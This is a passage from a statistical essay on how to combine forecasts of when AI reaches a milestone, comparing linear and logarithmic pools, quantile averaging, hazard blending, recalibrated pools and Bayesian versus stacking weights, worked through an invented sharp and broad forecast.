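The linear pool avoids this problem because it averages the probabilities of the same event, and "within five years" is the same event on any scale. The result of quantile averaging depends on how we measure the distance between dates. *Statistical data analysis in the Wasserstein space* (2019) makes the general point that an average of several distributions depends on the distance used to compare them. For example, years 3 and 30 are 27 years apart, as are years 30 and 57, but on a log scale the first gap is a factor of ten and the second is less than a factor of two.

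The source of the forecasters' disagreement can suggest a scale for averaging. In the simplest structural model, the time to arrival is the remaining distance, in orders of magnitude of compute, divided by the growth rate. If two modelers disagree only about the distance, averaging their distances is the same as averaging years. If they disagree only about the growth rate, averaging their growth rates is the same as averaging speeds. This doesn't help much with a base-rate forecast, which contains neither a distance nor a growth rate.

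Log years are the most convenient scale for averaging the two invented forecasts. The logarithm of each arrival time follows a bell curve, and averaging the quantiles of bell curves gives another bell curve with the average center and spread. The result is a lognormal with a median of 9.5 years and an *s* of 0.8. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that quantile averaging keeps forecasts within the same family only when the members of that family differ by a shift and a stretch.

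The averaged date can fall where both forecasts give arrival a low probability. At 9.5 years, the sharp forecast gives a 99.8% chance that AI has already reached the milestone, and the broad one gives 17%. Averaging log years puts 61% of the probability between years 5 and 20, where the sharp forecast puts 10% and the broad one 30%. The 61% could be reasonable if the sharp model is roughly right but too early by a factor of three. If exactly one forecast is right, the chance of arrival in that period is either 10% or 30%, so 61% is far too high.

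### The case for averaging dates

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, argue that averaging dates gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but a narrower forecast. For the invented pair, both methods give a mean of 32.4 years, but the standard deviation is 56 years for averaged dates and 83 for averaged probabilities (the linear pool). The narrower forecast is better if the linear pool is too wide, as it tends to be when the individual forecasts are calibrated.

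They tested the two rules on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was underconfident and, more surprisingly, when it was overconfident. Wang and colleagues explain that a narrower forecast could still improve on an overconfident pool because quantile averaging also changes the forecast's shape, moving probability out of the tails and into the "shoulders" on either side of the center.

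Like the logarithmic pool's single hump, averaged dates make most sense when forecasters have estimated the same quantity with different errors. If two people with similar methods estimate that a project will take 10 and 14 months, most of us would plan for about 12. Combining forecasts from three people who run the same structural model with different inputs is roughly like this, but combining a base rate with a model that may not work is not.

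Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, objects that the width of the averaged forecast does not depend on how far apart the original forecasts are. If the broad forecast in the invented pair had a median of 300 years, averaging log years would give a combined median of 30 years, but the 90% quantile would still be 7.8 times the 10% quantile. The logarithmic pool of the pair has the same weakness. Cooke found that averaged quantiles were overconfident in more than half of 49 expert studies.

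Cooke does recommend averaging quantiles for interpolation. Suppose experts have forecast how widely a pollutant spreads 10 and 20 kilometers downwind, and we need a forecast for 15. Averaging the probabilities can give a more uncertain forecast than the one for 20 kilometers, which makes no sense if uncertainty grows with distance. Averaging the quantiles avoids this. The same would apply to AI if one forecaster put an automated coder 3 years away and an AI that can do every job 30 years away, and we wanted a date for a milestone of intermediate difficulty. The two forecasts would be about different events, so there would be no disagreement to represent.

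Unlike the linear pool, quantile averaging lets a forecaster give a forecast more weight at some quantiles than at others. A forecaster who trusts the model about the near term and base rates about the long term could put 80% of the weight on the sharp forecast at the 10% quantile, 50% at the median and 20% at the 90% quantile. Averaging log years then gives 2.3, 9.5 and 72 years. Weights that change in the other direction can put the quantiles in an impossible order. With 20% on the sharp forecast at the 10% quantile and 80% at the median, the 10% quantile is 5.0 years, which is later than the median of 4.8. Taylor and Meng note that varying the weights requires restrictions to prevent such crossings.

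### Forecasts that include "never"

Suppose the broad forecast gave "never" a 20% probability. Its cumulative probability would level off at 80%, so its 90% date would be infinitely far away. The average of 5 years and infinity is infinity, so the combined forecast would never reach 90% either. Averaging dates would give "never" the full 20%, even if the broad forecast had only 1% of the weight. An equal-weight linear pool would give it 10%, and the logarithmic pool would give it zero.

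Published forecasts have a milder version of this problem. Epoch AI's comparison lists the median of Davidson's base-rate forecast as "after 2100", which can't be averaged with the biological anchors median of 2052. The simplest version of Davidson's formula gives a specific median, 363 years after 2020. Averaging the two medians then gives about 2217, or 2128 using the logarithms of years after 2020. Both answers depend on what the formula implies about the 24th century, which is a poor basis for an AI forecast. The linear pool requires only each forecast's probability by a chosen date. For 2050, these were 11% and 47%, which average to 29%.

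When a forecast includes some chance that AI never reaches the milestone, the probability of "never" can be averaged separately from the dates, which are then averaged only over the cases where AI does reach it. The weights on the dates should reflect each forecast's probability of arrival. If the broad forecast has an 80% chance of arrival and the sharp one has 100%, then equal weights overall mean that the broad forecast should get a weight of 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%, when averaging the dates.

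Taylor and Meng's own proposal, angular averaging, also handles "never", at least in principle. It averages the two curves along a downward-sloping line, between the vertical direction of the linear pool and the horizontal direction of quantile averaging. Such a line crosses a flat curve exactly once, so there is always a point to average, and the combined chance of "never" is the average of the two forecasts' chances. But they choose the slope by scoring past forecasts, in their case of weekly COVID-19 deaths, and there is little comparable data for AI milestones.

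### The linear pool's hazard

People who think in terms of "a few percent a year" may prefer to average hazards. The exact version uses the hazard rate *h*, which is the probability density divided by the survival probability *S*. This rate is almost equal to the yearly hazard when the hazard is small, but the two differ when it is large. For example, the sharp forecast's 57% hazard in year five corresponds to an average rate of 0.85 a year, because e^−0.85 is 0.43, or 1 − 0.57.

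The linear pool averages both densities and survival probabilities. Since a forecast's density is its hazard rate times its survival probability, the pool's hazard rate is

h_pool = (w × S_sharp × h_sharp + (1 − w) × S_broad × h_broad) / (w × S_sharp + (1 − w) × S_broad).

This is an average of the two hazards in which each forecast counts in proportion to its weight times the probability it has left. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) gives the same formula for a mixture of two kinds of lifetime and notes that these proportions change with age even though the mixing weights are fixed.

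The same holds for yearly hazards. At the end of year four, the sharp forecast has 24% of its probability left and the broad one has 95%. With equal weights, the sharp forecast's share is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.95), or 20%. The pool's hazard for year five is therefore 0.20 × 57% + 0.80 × 2.2%, or about 13%. The last column below averages the same yearly hazards with the weights kept at 50% each:

| Year | Sharp hazard | Broad hazard | Sharp forecast's share | Linear pool's hazard | Hazard with fixed weights |
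|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 1.0% | 50% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 41% | 1.6% | 46% | 20% | 21% |
| 5 | 57% | 2.2% | 20% | 13% | 30% |
| 10 | 57% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 30% |

The linear pool's hazard peaks around year three and then drops to under 3%, although neither forecast's own hazard falls much over these years. The pool's hazard falls because each year without arrival counts against the sharp forecast, so a planner should not read the drop as a prediction that AI progress will slow down. Hard drives show the same effect. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) explains that when the models in a fleet fail at different constant rates, the fleet's failure rate falls over time because the weaker models fail first, even though no individual drive becomes more reliable with age.

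### Averaging hazards with fixed weights

If the weights stay fixed, the result is a different rule. Survival is e raised to minus the accumulated hazard, so averaging the hazard rates means averaging the logarithms of survival:

S_pool(t) = S_sharp(t)^w × S_broad(t)^(1 − w).

This is the weighted geometric mean of the survival probabilities, an identity that *On the Study of Weighted Fractional Cumulative Residual Inaccuracy* (2025) also uses. At five years the two survival probabilities are 10.1% and 93.2%. The square root of their product is 31%, so the chance of arrival is 69%. At ten years it is 97%. Pooling densities gave almost the same figures, 70% and 97%. Like the logarithmic pool, this rule gives an outcome such as "never" zero probability if either forecast does.

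The linear pool is equivalent to tossing a coin once, at the start, to decide whether the sharp or the broad forecast describes the world from then on. It gives a 48% chance of arrival within five years. Averaging the yearly hazards is equivalent to tossing again every January to decide which forecast's hazard applies that year, and it raises the chance to 63%. With a new toss every moment, the chance is 69%. The single toss is a much better description of our uncertainty about a structural model of AI progress, because the model is either roughly right about the next decade or it isn't.

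If the two forecasts described independent routes to the milestone, it would be right to add their hazards instead of averaging them. AI would reach the milestone by whichever route succeeded first, so the survival probabilities would multiply. The chance of arrival within five years would be 91%, higher than in either forecast. But a base rate for AI as a whole already includes the route in the structural model, so adding the two hazards would count that route twice.

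### Hazard blending

Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, propose a rule called hazard blending, which they tried on forecasts of the first hard frost in Norway and nearby regions. Each of their forecasts is an ensemble, a set of simulated seasons. For each day, let *d₁* and *d₂* be the numbers of simulations in the two ensembles in which frost arrives that day, and let *n₁* and *n₂* be the numbers still without frost just before it. The blended hazard is

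λ = (ω d₁ + (1 − ω) d₂) / (ω n₁ + (1 − ω) n₂),

and the combined survival probability is the product of (1 − λ) over all the days so far.

Despite its name, this is the linear pool in another form, as long as every simulation runs until frost arrives. Write *R* for the denominator, the weighted number of simulations still without frost. Subtracting the day's arrivals from *R* leaves the next day's *R*, so 1 − λ is the next day's *R* divided by today's. When we multiply these fractions together, everything cancels except the last *R* over the first. If the ensembles began with *N₁* and *N₂* simulations, this leaves

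S_pool = v × S₁ + (1 − v) × S₂, where v = ω N₁ / (ω N₁ + (1 − ω) N₂).

The blending weight ω applies to each simulation, so a large ensemble needs a small ω. For one Swedish location, Cunen and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.09 on the seasonal forecast under hazard blending and 0.49 under the linear pool. The seasonal ensemble had roughly 150 members and its competitor had 11, so an ω of 0.09 gives a *v* of about 57%, not far from the linear pool's 49%. They report that the two methods usually give similar curves.

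Hazard blending becomes a separate rule when some simulations stop early. The smaller ensemble ran for only 46 days, so a simulation with no frost by then shows only that frost comes later. Statisticians call such a simulation censored. It drops out of the count *n₂* without adding to the arrivals *d₂*, and from then on the seasonal forecast alone determines the hazard.

This could be useful for AI forecasts, because a modeler may trust a projection of computing power for five years and have no view after that. If we treat the sharp forecast as censored at year five, the blended forecast matches the linear pool until then, with a 48% chance of arrival by year five, and afterwards follows the broad forecast's hazard. The chance of arrival within ten years is 55%, compared with 59% for the linear pool. The calculation assumes that the broad forecast applies to the cases the modeler left open,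 which is probably a better guess than extending the model beyond the five years the modeler trusts.

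## How sharpness and calibration trade off

For the invented pair of forecasts, the 90% quantile is 82 years under the equal-weight linear pool and 7.5 years under the logarithmic pool of the densities. The narrower logarithmic pool is more useful if it is calibrated; otherwise, the wider linear pool is safer.

### Why neither property is enough

Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Sharpness alone is worthless because anyone can achieve it. For example, a forecaster who names the exact day a milestone will arrive makes the sharpest possible forecast, but will almost certainly be wrong.

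Calibration alone is also too weak. The usual check takes each past forecast and finds the cumulative probability it gave at the value that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, these numbers, called probability integral transform (PIT) values, spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the simulation of an ideal forecaster and one who ignores the day's state, both passed this check. So did a third, who each day picked at random one of three flawed methods: one too high, one too low and one too wide. Every single forecast was wrong, but the errors offset each other:

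| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% range | Average width of that range | Average log penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Random choice of flawed methods | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |
| Ignores the day's state | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |

Coverage barely separates the three, while width and the log score rank them correctly.

Gneiting and colleagues offered the principle as a conjecture that the sharpest forecaster who is calibrated in a strong enough sense is the ideal one, but they did not specify how strong that sense must be. They also constructed forecasts that pass the PIT check but are narrower, on average, than the true distributions. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, complained that they had not defined calibration or an ideal forecast generally enough.

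A more practical obstacle for AI milestones is that the principle applies only to forecasters whose calibration someone has checked. If we knew that both forecasts were calibrated, we would choose the sharp one over the broad one, but we can't determine from a single arrival date whether either is.

### Averaging calibrated forecasts makes them too wide

Gneiting and Ranjan proved that a linear pool of different calibrated forecasts is always too wide. The pool's PIT value, which is the cumulative probability it assigns at the outcome, is the weighted average of the components' PIT values. Because the components' PIT values are not perfectly correlated, their average varies less than they do. The pool's PIT values therefore bunch around 50%, which means that outcomes land near the middle of the pooled forecast too often.

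Suppose a project's delay relative to the plan is the sum of two independent parts, one caused by suppliers and one by staff. Each part follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one month. Forecaster A knows the supplier part but not the staff part, so A forecasts a bell curve centered on the supplier part with a standard deviation of one month. Forecaster B knows only the staff part and forecasts a bell curve of the same width centered on that. Both forecasters are calibrated.

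A forecast's probability integral transform (PIT) value is the probability it gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If two forecasts have independent, uniformly distributed PIT values, pooling them by averaging their probability distributions with equal weights produces PIT values that follow a triangular distribution peaking at 50%. The pool's 50% range then contains the outcome 75% of the time, and its 90% range contains it 99% of the time.

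Krüger measures the size of the error by comparing the penalty a forecast should receive if it were true (its implied penalty) with the penalty it actually receives. When the two match for each component, pooling raises the implied penalty by the expected disagreement and lowers the actual penalty by the same amount, so the pool's actual penalty is lower than its implied penalty by exactly twice the expected disagreement.

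In the project example, under squared error, the two forecasters' disagreement averages 0.5. This raises the pool's average variance to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and lowers the average squared error of its mean to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The pool's variance therefore overstates the mean's average squared error by a factor of three.

Quantile averaging does better here, giving a bell curve with a variance of 1, which is still twice the real squared error. Krüger proves that quantile averaging does better in general under the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to whole distributions. Quantile averages of such forecasts are underconfident, but they imply no more uncertainty than the linear pool. They also fail a stricter test of calibration, which requires that a user who sees only the forecast has no reason to adjust it.

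A combined forecast can be too wide and still be more accurate than any of the forecasts in it. Gneiting and Ranjan simulated three calibrated forecasters who shared some information and each had some private information. The linear pool of their forecasts was clearly too wide, but its average log score (−1.92) was better than the best individual forecaster's (−1.99) because it used all three forecasters' private information.

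A base rate and a model are a less favorable pair, since the model may already include the base rate. In the same way, the ideal forecaster already has all the information used by the one who ignores the day's state. Their equal-weight pool has an average variance of 1.75 and a squared error of 1.25, compared with a squared error of 1 for the ideal forecaster alone. If the structural model were calibrated and already included the base rate, pooling would make the forecast too wide and less accurate than the model alone.

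### When the extra width helps

The theorem assumes calibrated components. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, showed that linear pooling can only harm calibration when the experts are already calibrated, but an equal-weight pool of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than any of them.

Suppose the two project forecasters each report a standard deviation of half a month when their errors have a standard deviation of one month, so each reports a quarter of the true variance. The pool's average variance is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which is 50% higher than its squared error, still 0.5.

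In Hora's data from training exercises, calibration improved quickly as the number of experts rose from one to five or six, and only modestly after that. A pool of one base rate and one structural model is at the bottom of that range. Adding several forecasts from the same model would probably help less than their number suggests, because a pooled forecast widens when its members disagree, and forecasts from the same model tend to agree.

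People are usually overconfident about quantities on which they get little feedback, such as the arrival dates of AI milestones. The speedup that the AI Futures forecasters reported in November 2026 was also well above what they had expected in August. One miss proves little, but ranges that are too narrow for the evidence produce misses like this. I think the widening that comes from combining forecasts probably helps when one of the components is a structural model and probably hurts when all of them are base rates.

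### Two repairs and the data they need

Someone who thinks a linear pool is too wide can narrow it. The beta-transformed pool, which Gneiting and Ranjan recommend, passes the pooled probability through a second curve:

F_beta(t) = B(w × F_sharp(t) + (1 − w) × F_broad(t)),

where B is the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. If both are 1, nothing changes. If they are equal and above 1, B pushes probabilities below 50% down and those above 50% up, which narrows the forecast around its median. Unequal values also shift it.

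Gneiting and Ranjan's fits to simulated data and to temperature forecasts gave parameter values near 1.5. With both parameters at 1.5, the equal-weight pool of the two invented forecasts keeps its median of 5.3 years, and its 10%–90% range narrows from 2.1–82 years to 2.4–54 years. The chance of arrival within five years stays at 48%. But the transformation treats "never" as a late date, so it would cut a pooled 10% chance of "never" to about 5%.

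Cunen and colleagues propose a Gaussian pool. It converts each cumulative probability into a position on a bell curve, averages the positions, and then corrects the result:

F_Gauss(t) = Φ((w × Φ⁻¹(F_sharp(t)) + (1 − w) × Φ⁻¹(F_broad(t)) − μ) / σ).

Here Φ⁻¹(u) is the number of standard deviations from the center of a bell curve at which its cumulative probability reaches u. A positive μ moves the forecast later, and a σ above 1 widens it.

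For the invented pair, equal weights, a μ of 0 and a σ of 1 give a lognormal with a median of 5.3 years and an *s* of 0.6. Its 10%–90% range is 2.5 to 11.5 years, which is already a confident forecast. Raising σ to about 3.6 would restore the linear pool's 90% quantile of 82 years, but it would also put a 10% chance on arrival within about four months, because σ lengthens both tails together.

Forecasters fit these parameters by choosing the values that would have scored best on past forecasts and outcomes. Cunen and colleagues simulated how many outcomes that takes. With 1,000 past outcomes, both repairs produced calibrated forecasts, and they beat the simple pools when the two sources were about equally informative, especially if one was biased. With 20 past outcomes, the same repairs made the forecasts too narrow. A version of the Gaussian pool that uses a fatter-tailed curve to allow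 for the small sample was much better calibrated. When one source was much better than the other and there were only 20 outcomes, every method of combining them did worse than the better source alone.

The frost forecasts had 19 past years of data for each location. After a separate correction for bias, the linear pool had an average penalty of 0.072, while the three-parameter beta and Gaussian pools had 0.076, slightly worse than the 0.075 from the historical record of frost dates. Without that correction, the beta pool did better than the linear pool, with a penalty of 0.075 against 0.084, because its extra parameters fixed errors that the linear pool left in.

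Each AI milestone arrives only once, so fitting either repair would require paired base-rate and model-based forecasts for at least a few dozen comparable milestones that AI has already reached or clearly missed. Gneiting and Ranjan say that the plain linear pool may be the best choice when training data are scarce. A forecaster can still choose α or σ by judgement, but that amounts to choosing how wide the combined forecast should be.

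### Scoring the invented pair

Without data to fit a repair, a forecaster has to choose among the unadjusted rules. The log score shows what each would cost. The table gives the log of the density, in probability per year, for arrival at four exact dates, with equal weights:

| Arrival at year | Broad | Sharp | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool of densities | Averaging log years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
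| 3 | −4.04 | −1.10 | −1.74 | −1.49 | −2.83 |
| 10 | −3.82 | −6.84 | −4.47 | −4.25 | −3.00 |
| 20 | −4.15 | −14.25 | −4.85 | −8.12 | −4.13 |
| 50 | −5.10 | −28.65 | −5.80 | −15.79 | −6.77 |

If AI reaches the milestone at year 3, the linear pool's log score is 0.26 lower than the logarithmic pool's, because the logarithmic pool gave that date about 1.3 times as much probability. If the milestone comes at year 20, the linear pool's score is 3.3 higher, because it gave that date 26 times as much probability. At year 50, its score is 10 higher.

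The logarithmic pool scores better whenever the two forecasts' densities are within a factor of 33 of each other. For this pair, that covers arrivals from about six months to ten and a half years. Averaging log years scores better than any other column at year 10, which is close to that rule's median and where both original forecasts are weak. It also scores slightly better than the broad forecast at year 20. Someone who expects the model to be roughly right but too early by a factor of about three would get the best scores from averaging log years.

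Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, give the logarithmic pool its own guarantee. In their setup, a forecaster hires several experts, pays each a share of that expert's own score, and is paid according to the score of the combined forecast. If the log score sets the payments, the logarithmic pool maximizes the forecaster's worst-case profit. For the invented pair, the profit is 1.08 whatever the arrival date. At year 20, for example, the two scores average −9.20 and the pool scores −8.12. The linear pool's profit is 4.35 at year 20 but zero at any date where both forecasts have the same density.

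That guarantee compares the pool with the average of the two forecasts' scores, which is very bad when one forecast fails badly. A ministry that does not know which forecast to trust will care more about how much worse the pool can score than the better forecast.

### What the weights guarantee

With equal weights, the linear pool's log score is never more than 0.69 below the better forecast's. Other weights set their own limits, because the pool's density at any date is at least as large as any one of the weighted densities it adds up:

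f_pool(t) ≥ w_i × f_i(t).

Taking logarithms gives

ln f_pool(t) ≥ ln f_i(t) − ln(1 / w_i).

The pool never scores worse than forecast *i* by more than ln(1/*w_i*), no matter when the milestone arrives or how confident the other forecasts were. This limit is 0.69 for a weight of 50%, 1.39 for 25%, 2.30 for 10% and 4.61 for 1%. In the table, the linear pool scores 0.69 worse than the broad forecast at years 20 and 50, matching the limit for a 50% weight, because the sharp forecast contributes almost nothing there.

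The same result holds in betting. Someone who splits a stake equally between two bettors ends up with at least half of what they would have had by giving the whole stake to the better one, so the natural logarithm of their wealth is at most 0.69 lower. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) studies a market in which every trader bets to maximize the long-run growth of their wealth. The market price is then an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, and it adjusts to outcomes exactly as Bayes' rule would.

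The limit also applies to the total score over a whole sequence of outcomes, rather than to each outcome separately, provided that the weights are updated by Bayes' rule. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives this for mixtures of models. Suppose a forecaster scores the question "has it arrived yet?" continuously for twenty years and the answer is always no. The linear pool ends 0.69 behind the broad forecast. Averaging the hazard rates with the weights fixed at 50% ends 6.7 behind it, because the sharp forecast's high hazard rate keeps the same weight and lowers the score every year.

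The logarithmic pool has no such limit. If a forecaster puts 90% of the weight on the sharp forecast and the milestone arrives at year 20, the linear pool scores −6.46, 2.3 below the broad forecast. The logarithmic pool scores −12.99, 8.8 below the broad forecast.

The quality of the forecasts in the pool limits the guarantee. If every forecast assigns an outcome almost no probability, the linear pool does too.

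### When to pay for the protection

The equal-weight linear pool scores about 0.40 lower than the logarithmic pool when averaged over the sharp forecast's distribution of dates, and about 8.2 higher when averaged over the broad forecast's. If one of the two forecasts is right, the logarithmic pool therefore has the higher expected score only for someone who is more than 95% sure that the sharp forecast is the right one.

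Even a decision-maker who trusts the model would do better with a linear pool that puts 95% of the weight on the sharp forecast than with an equal-weight logarithmic pool. The linear pool can never fall more than 0.05 behind the sharp forecast or more than 3.0 behind the broad one, while the logarithmic pool falls behind them by 0.16 and 8.7 on average. So when the doubt is about which forecast is right, that decision-maker should raise the model's weight in the linear pool rather than switch to the logarithmic pool.

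There is less reason to give up sharpness for calibration when the base-rate and model-based forecasts are two noisy estimates of the same quantity, or when the modeler has a long record of calibrated forecasts on similar questions.

The choice between pooling rules also depends on which probability matters to the decision. Suppose the ministry should act if the probability of some event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. The linear pool gives a 48% chance of arrival within five years and the logarithmic pool of densities gives 70%, so the choice of rule changes the decision only if that ratio is between 48% and 70%. For no arrival within twenty years, the two rules give 32% and 0.1%. If the ministry is deciding whether to close a training program that would be needed only if AI were slow to arrive, the linear pool favors keeping it and the logarithmic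 pool favors closing it at almost any plausible ratio below 32%. When a decision is hard to reverse and depends on an outcome that the sharp forecast nearly rules out, it is worth accepting the linear pool's loss of at most 0.69 in log score.

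## How much weight each forecast should get

The result of a linear pool depends heavily on the weights. Raising the sharp forecast's weight from 30% to 70% raises the ministry's five-year probability from 32% to 65%. Forecasters can set weights by judging whether a model's assumptions hold, looking at track records, updating on what has happened since the forecasts were made, or fitting weights to past data. There are few past outcomes for AI milestones to fit weights to, so most published weights on AI forecasts are judgements.

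### Judging whether the assumptions hold

If a forecast's weight is the chance that its assumptions hold, those assumptions should include the model's parameter values, which can matter as much as its equations. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and METR's researcher suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value. Someone who fully trusts the equations but is unsure about this parameter should still doubt the 2028 date. The AI Futures Project's random draws of parameter values account for only part of that doubt.

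The weight a forecaster gives a model can also be inferred from their other answers. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put such a low probability on transformative AI that they can have given Epoch's Direct Approach at most about 7% weight.

### Updating the weights as years pass

If the weights are probabilities, Bayes' rule changes them with each year that passes without the milestone. For the invented pair, starting from two different weights, this gives:

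| Years without the milestone | Sharp forecast's weight, starting at 50% | Sharp forecast's weight, starting at 90% | Chance of arrival in the next five years, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 48% |
| 2 | 46% | 89% | 51% |
| 3 | 34% | 82% | 41% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 49% | 20% |
| 7 | 1.9% | 15% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 13% |

Two quiet years barely count against the sharp forecast, because it implied an 84% chance of them. If the quiet continues, the forecast loses most of its weight by year five and has little left by year ten, even for someone who began 90% sure of it.

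With equal weights today, the sharp forecast's expected weight in five years is still 50%, so the chance that its weight will fall is no reason to lower it now. The milestone has a 48% chance of arriving within five years, which would raise the weight to 93%, and a 52% chance of not arriving by then, which would lower it to 9.8%. The average of those two weights, weighted by their chances, is 50%. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a post by the forecasting company FutureSearch, makes the same point about dates, that good Bayesians should not be able to predict the direction of their next update. A forecaster who expects to give the model less weight in a year, whatever happens, should lower its weight now.

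Evidence about progress is harder to use than evidence about arrival, because we need to know how likely it was under both forecasts. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup they had inferred from a METR report. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 gave a later date, because the two figures together implied that the speedup was growing more slowly than in most of the runs that matched only the November figure.

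Filtering runs this way is Bayesian updating inside one model, so it does not tell us how much to trust that model against a rival. To compare them, we need the probability each gave this speedup in advance. The model gave it less than 4%. If we use 4% and start with equal weights, the model's weight would rise to 80% if the rival were a base-rate forecast that gave the speedup 1%, but fall to 17% if the rival gave it 20%. A base-rate forecast of an arrival date usually doesn't include a probability for speedups, so the person combining the forecasts has to guess one.

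People can react very differently to the same report. Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting, but also argued that many of them should have updated months earlier.

### When every model is wrong

Bayesian model averaging applies the same rule to a whole dataset. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that this is appropriate when one of the candidate models is true, which statisticians call the M-closed case. If none is true, nearly all the weight ends up on the model closest to the truth in log score. If, in addition, nobody can write down the true model, the problem is called M-open, and AI forecasting surely belongs in this category.

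Suppose we ask many questions like "will AI pass this test within a year?", and exactly half resolve yes, with no predictable pattern. A structural model gives 70% every time, and a base-rate forecast gives 20%. For each yes and no together, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the base rate assigns 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If we start with equal weights and update them by Bayes' rule, the model has 94% of the weight after 20 questions, and the odds in its favor are about 800,000 to 1 after 100. The pooled forecast is then 70%, and it stays there as more questions resolve.

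Stacking instead chooses the weights that make the *combined* forecast score best. Here it gives the model 60%, because 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%, which is correct. The average log score is −0.69, compared with −0.78 for the model alone. In general, stacking picks the weights *w_k* that maximize

(1/n) Σ_i ln( Σ_k w_k × p_k(y_i | all the other data) ),

where *p_k* is the probability that model *k* gives to observation *y_i* after learning from all the other observations. Leaving out *y_i* stops a model from earning credit for data it has already seen. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives the method a Bayesian justification for cases where the true model is not on the list.

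Bayesian model averaging is also sensitive to how wide a model's priors are. Yao and colleagues describe a model with a parameter that the data place between −1 and 1. Widening the parameter's prior from a scale of 10 to 1,000 hardly changes the fitted predictions, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about 100. A modeler who chose very wide priors out of caution could lose nearly all of the weight to a less careful rival with similar predictions.

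Bayesian averaging and stacking can choose completely different weights and still predict about equally well. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, had a language model write 250 candidate statistical models of annual losses from natural hazards in US counties. They fitted the usable models to 20 counties and tested the combinations on 10 others. For hurricanes, Bayesian averaging put all of the weight on one model. Stacking put 76% and 24% on two other models and almost nothing on the one Bayesian averaging chose. Their scores on the test counties were −5.983 and −5.999, a negligible difference. The test is too small to show which weights were better, but the disagreement shows that 20 observations can leave the weights poorly determined.

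An AI milestone gives us only one observation, and stacking fitted to a single outcome puts all the weight on whichever forecast gave that outcome the higher probability. Stacking therefore needs many comparable questions. Yao and colleagues would ideally avoid weights by building one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. For AI, that could be a structural model with a yearly chance, taken from base rates, that its main trend breaks.

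### Track records and the case for equal weights

We can use the same Bayesian update to weight forecasters by their record on similar questions. If AI reached the milestone after exactly three years, the sharp forecast's density at that date would have been 19 times the broad one's, so equal starting weights would become 95% on the sharp forecast. We could use those weights for the next milestone if we thought the same method would work as well there.

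With many past errors, we can calculate weights directly. Wang and colleagues trace the standard formula to Bates and Granger (1969). For two unbiased forecasts of a single number, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a correlation of ρ between the errors, the weight on the first that minimizes the squared error of the average is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Suppose one forecaster's errors have a variance of 1 and another's have a variance of 4. If the errors are uncorrelated, the better forecaster gets 80% of the weight. If the correlation is 0.5, the better forecaster gets all of it. If it is 0.8, the weights are 133% and −33%, which means subtracting part of the worse forecast to cancel the shared error. Negative weights could produce negative probabilities in a linear pool. AI forecasters read the same news and study the same trends, so their errors are probably correlated,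 but nobody has enough outcomes to estimate by how much.

Even with plenty of data, the calculated weights often do worse than a simple average, a result forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues report that the simple average beat the individual methods in the first M-competition, a contest over 1,001 data series, and that an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series in the later M4 competition. Few elaborate schemes beat the average in forecasts of economic growth and unemployment.

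Weights estimated from past accuracy contain errors, which can make the combined forecast worse than a simple average. If two equally accurate forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors, and each is weighted in inverse proportion to its total squared error on *n* past outcomes, the combined forecast's expected squared error is higher than with equal weights by a fraction of 1/(n + 1). That is 9% with ten outcomes and 50% with one. Equal weights lose little accuracy when the forecasts are similar in quality. If one forecast's error variance is 1.5 times the other's, equal weights give an expected squared error only 4% above the best possible. If it is four times the other's, the increase is 56%.

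A base-rate forecast and a structural model may well differ in quality by that much, and we don't know which is better. The competitions are therefore weak evidence for giving them equal weights. Wang and colleagues add that averaging helps most when the forecasts are accurate and different from each other. Equal weights are still a reasonable default for the invented pair, mainly because we have no good way to estimate better ones.

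Equal weighting also depends on how we count the forecasts. If we pool the three AI Futures forecasters with one base rate and weight all four equally, 75% of the weight goes to people who use the same model. It would be better to divide the weight between approaches first, then among the forecasts within each.

### Epoch's weights for models and people

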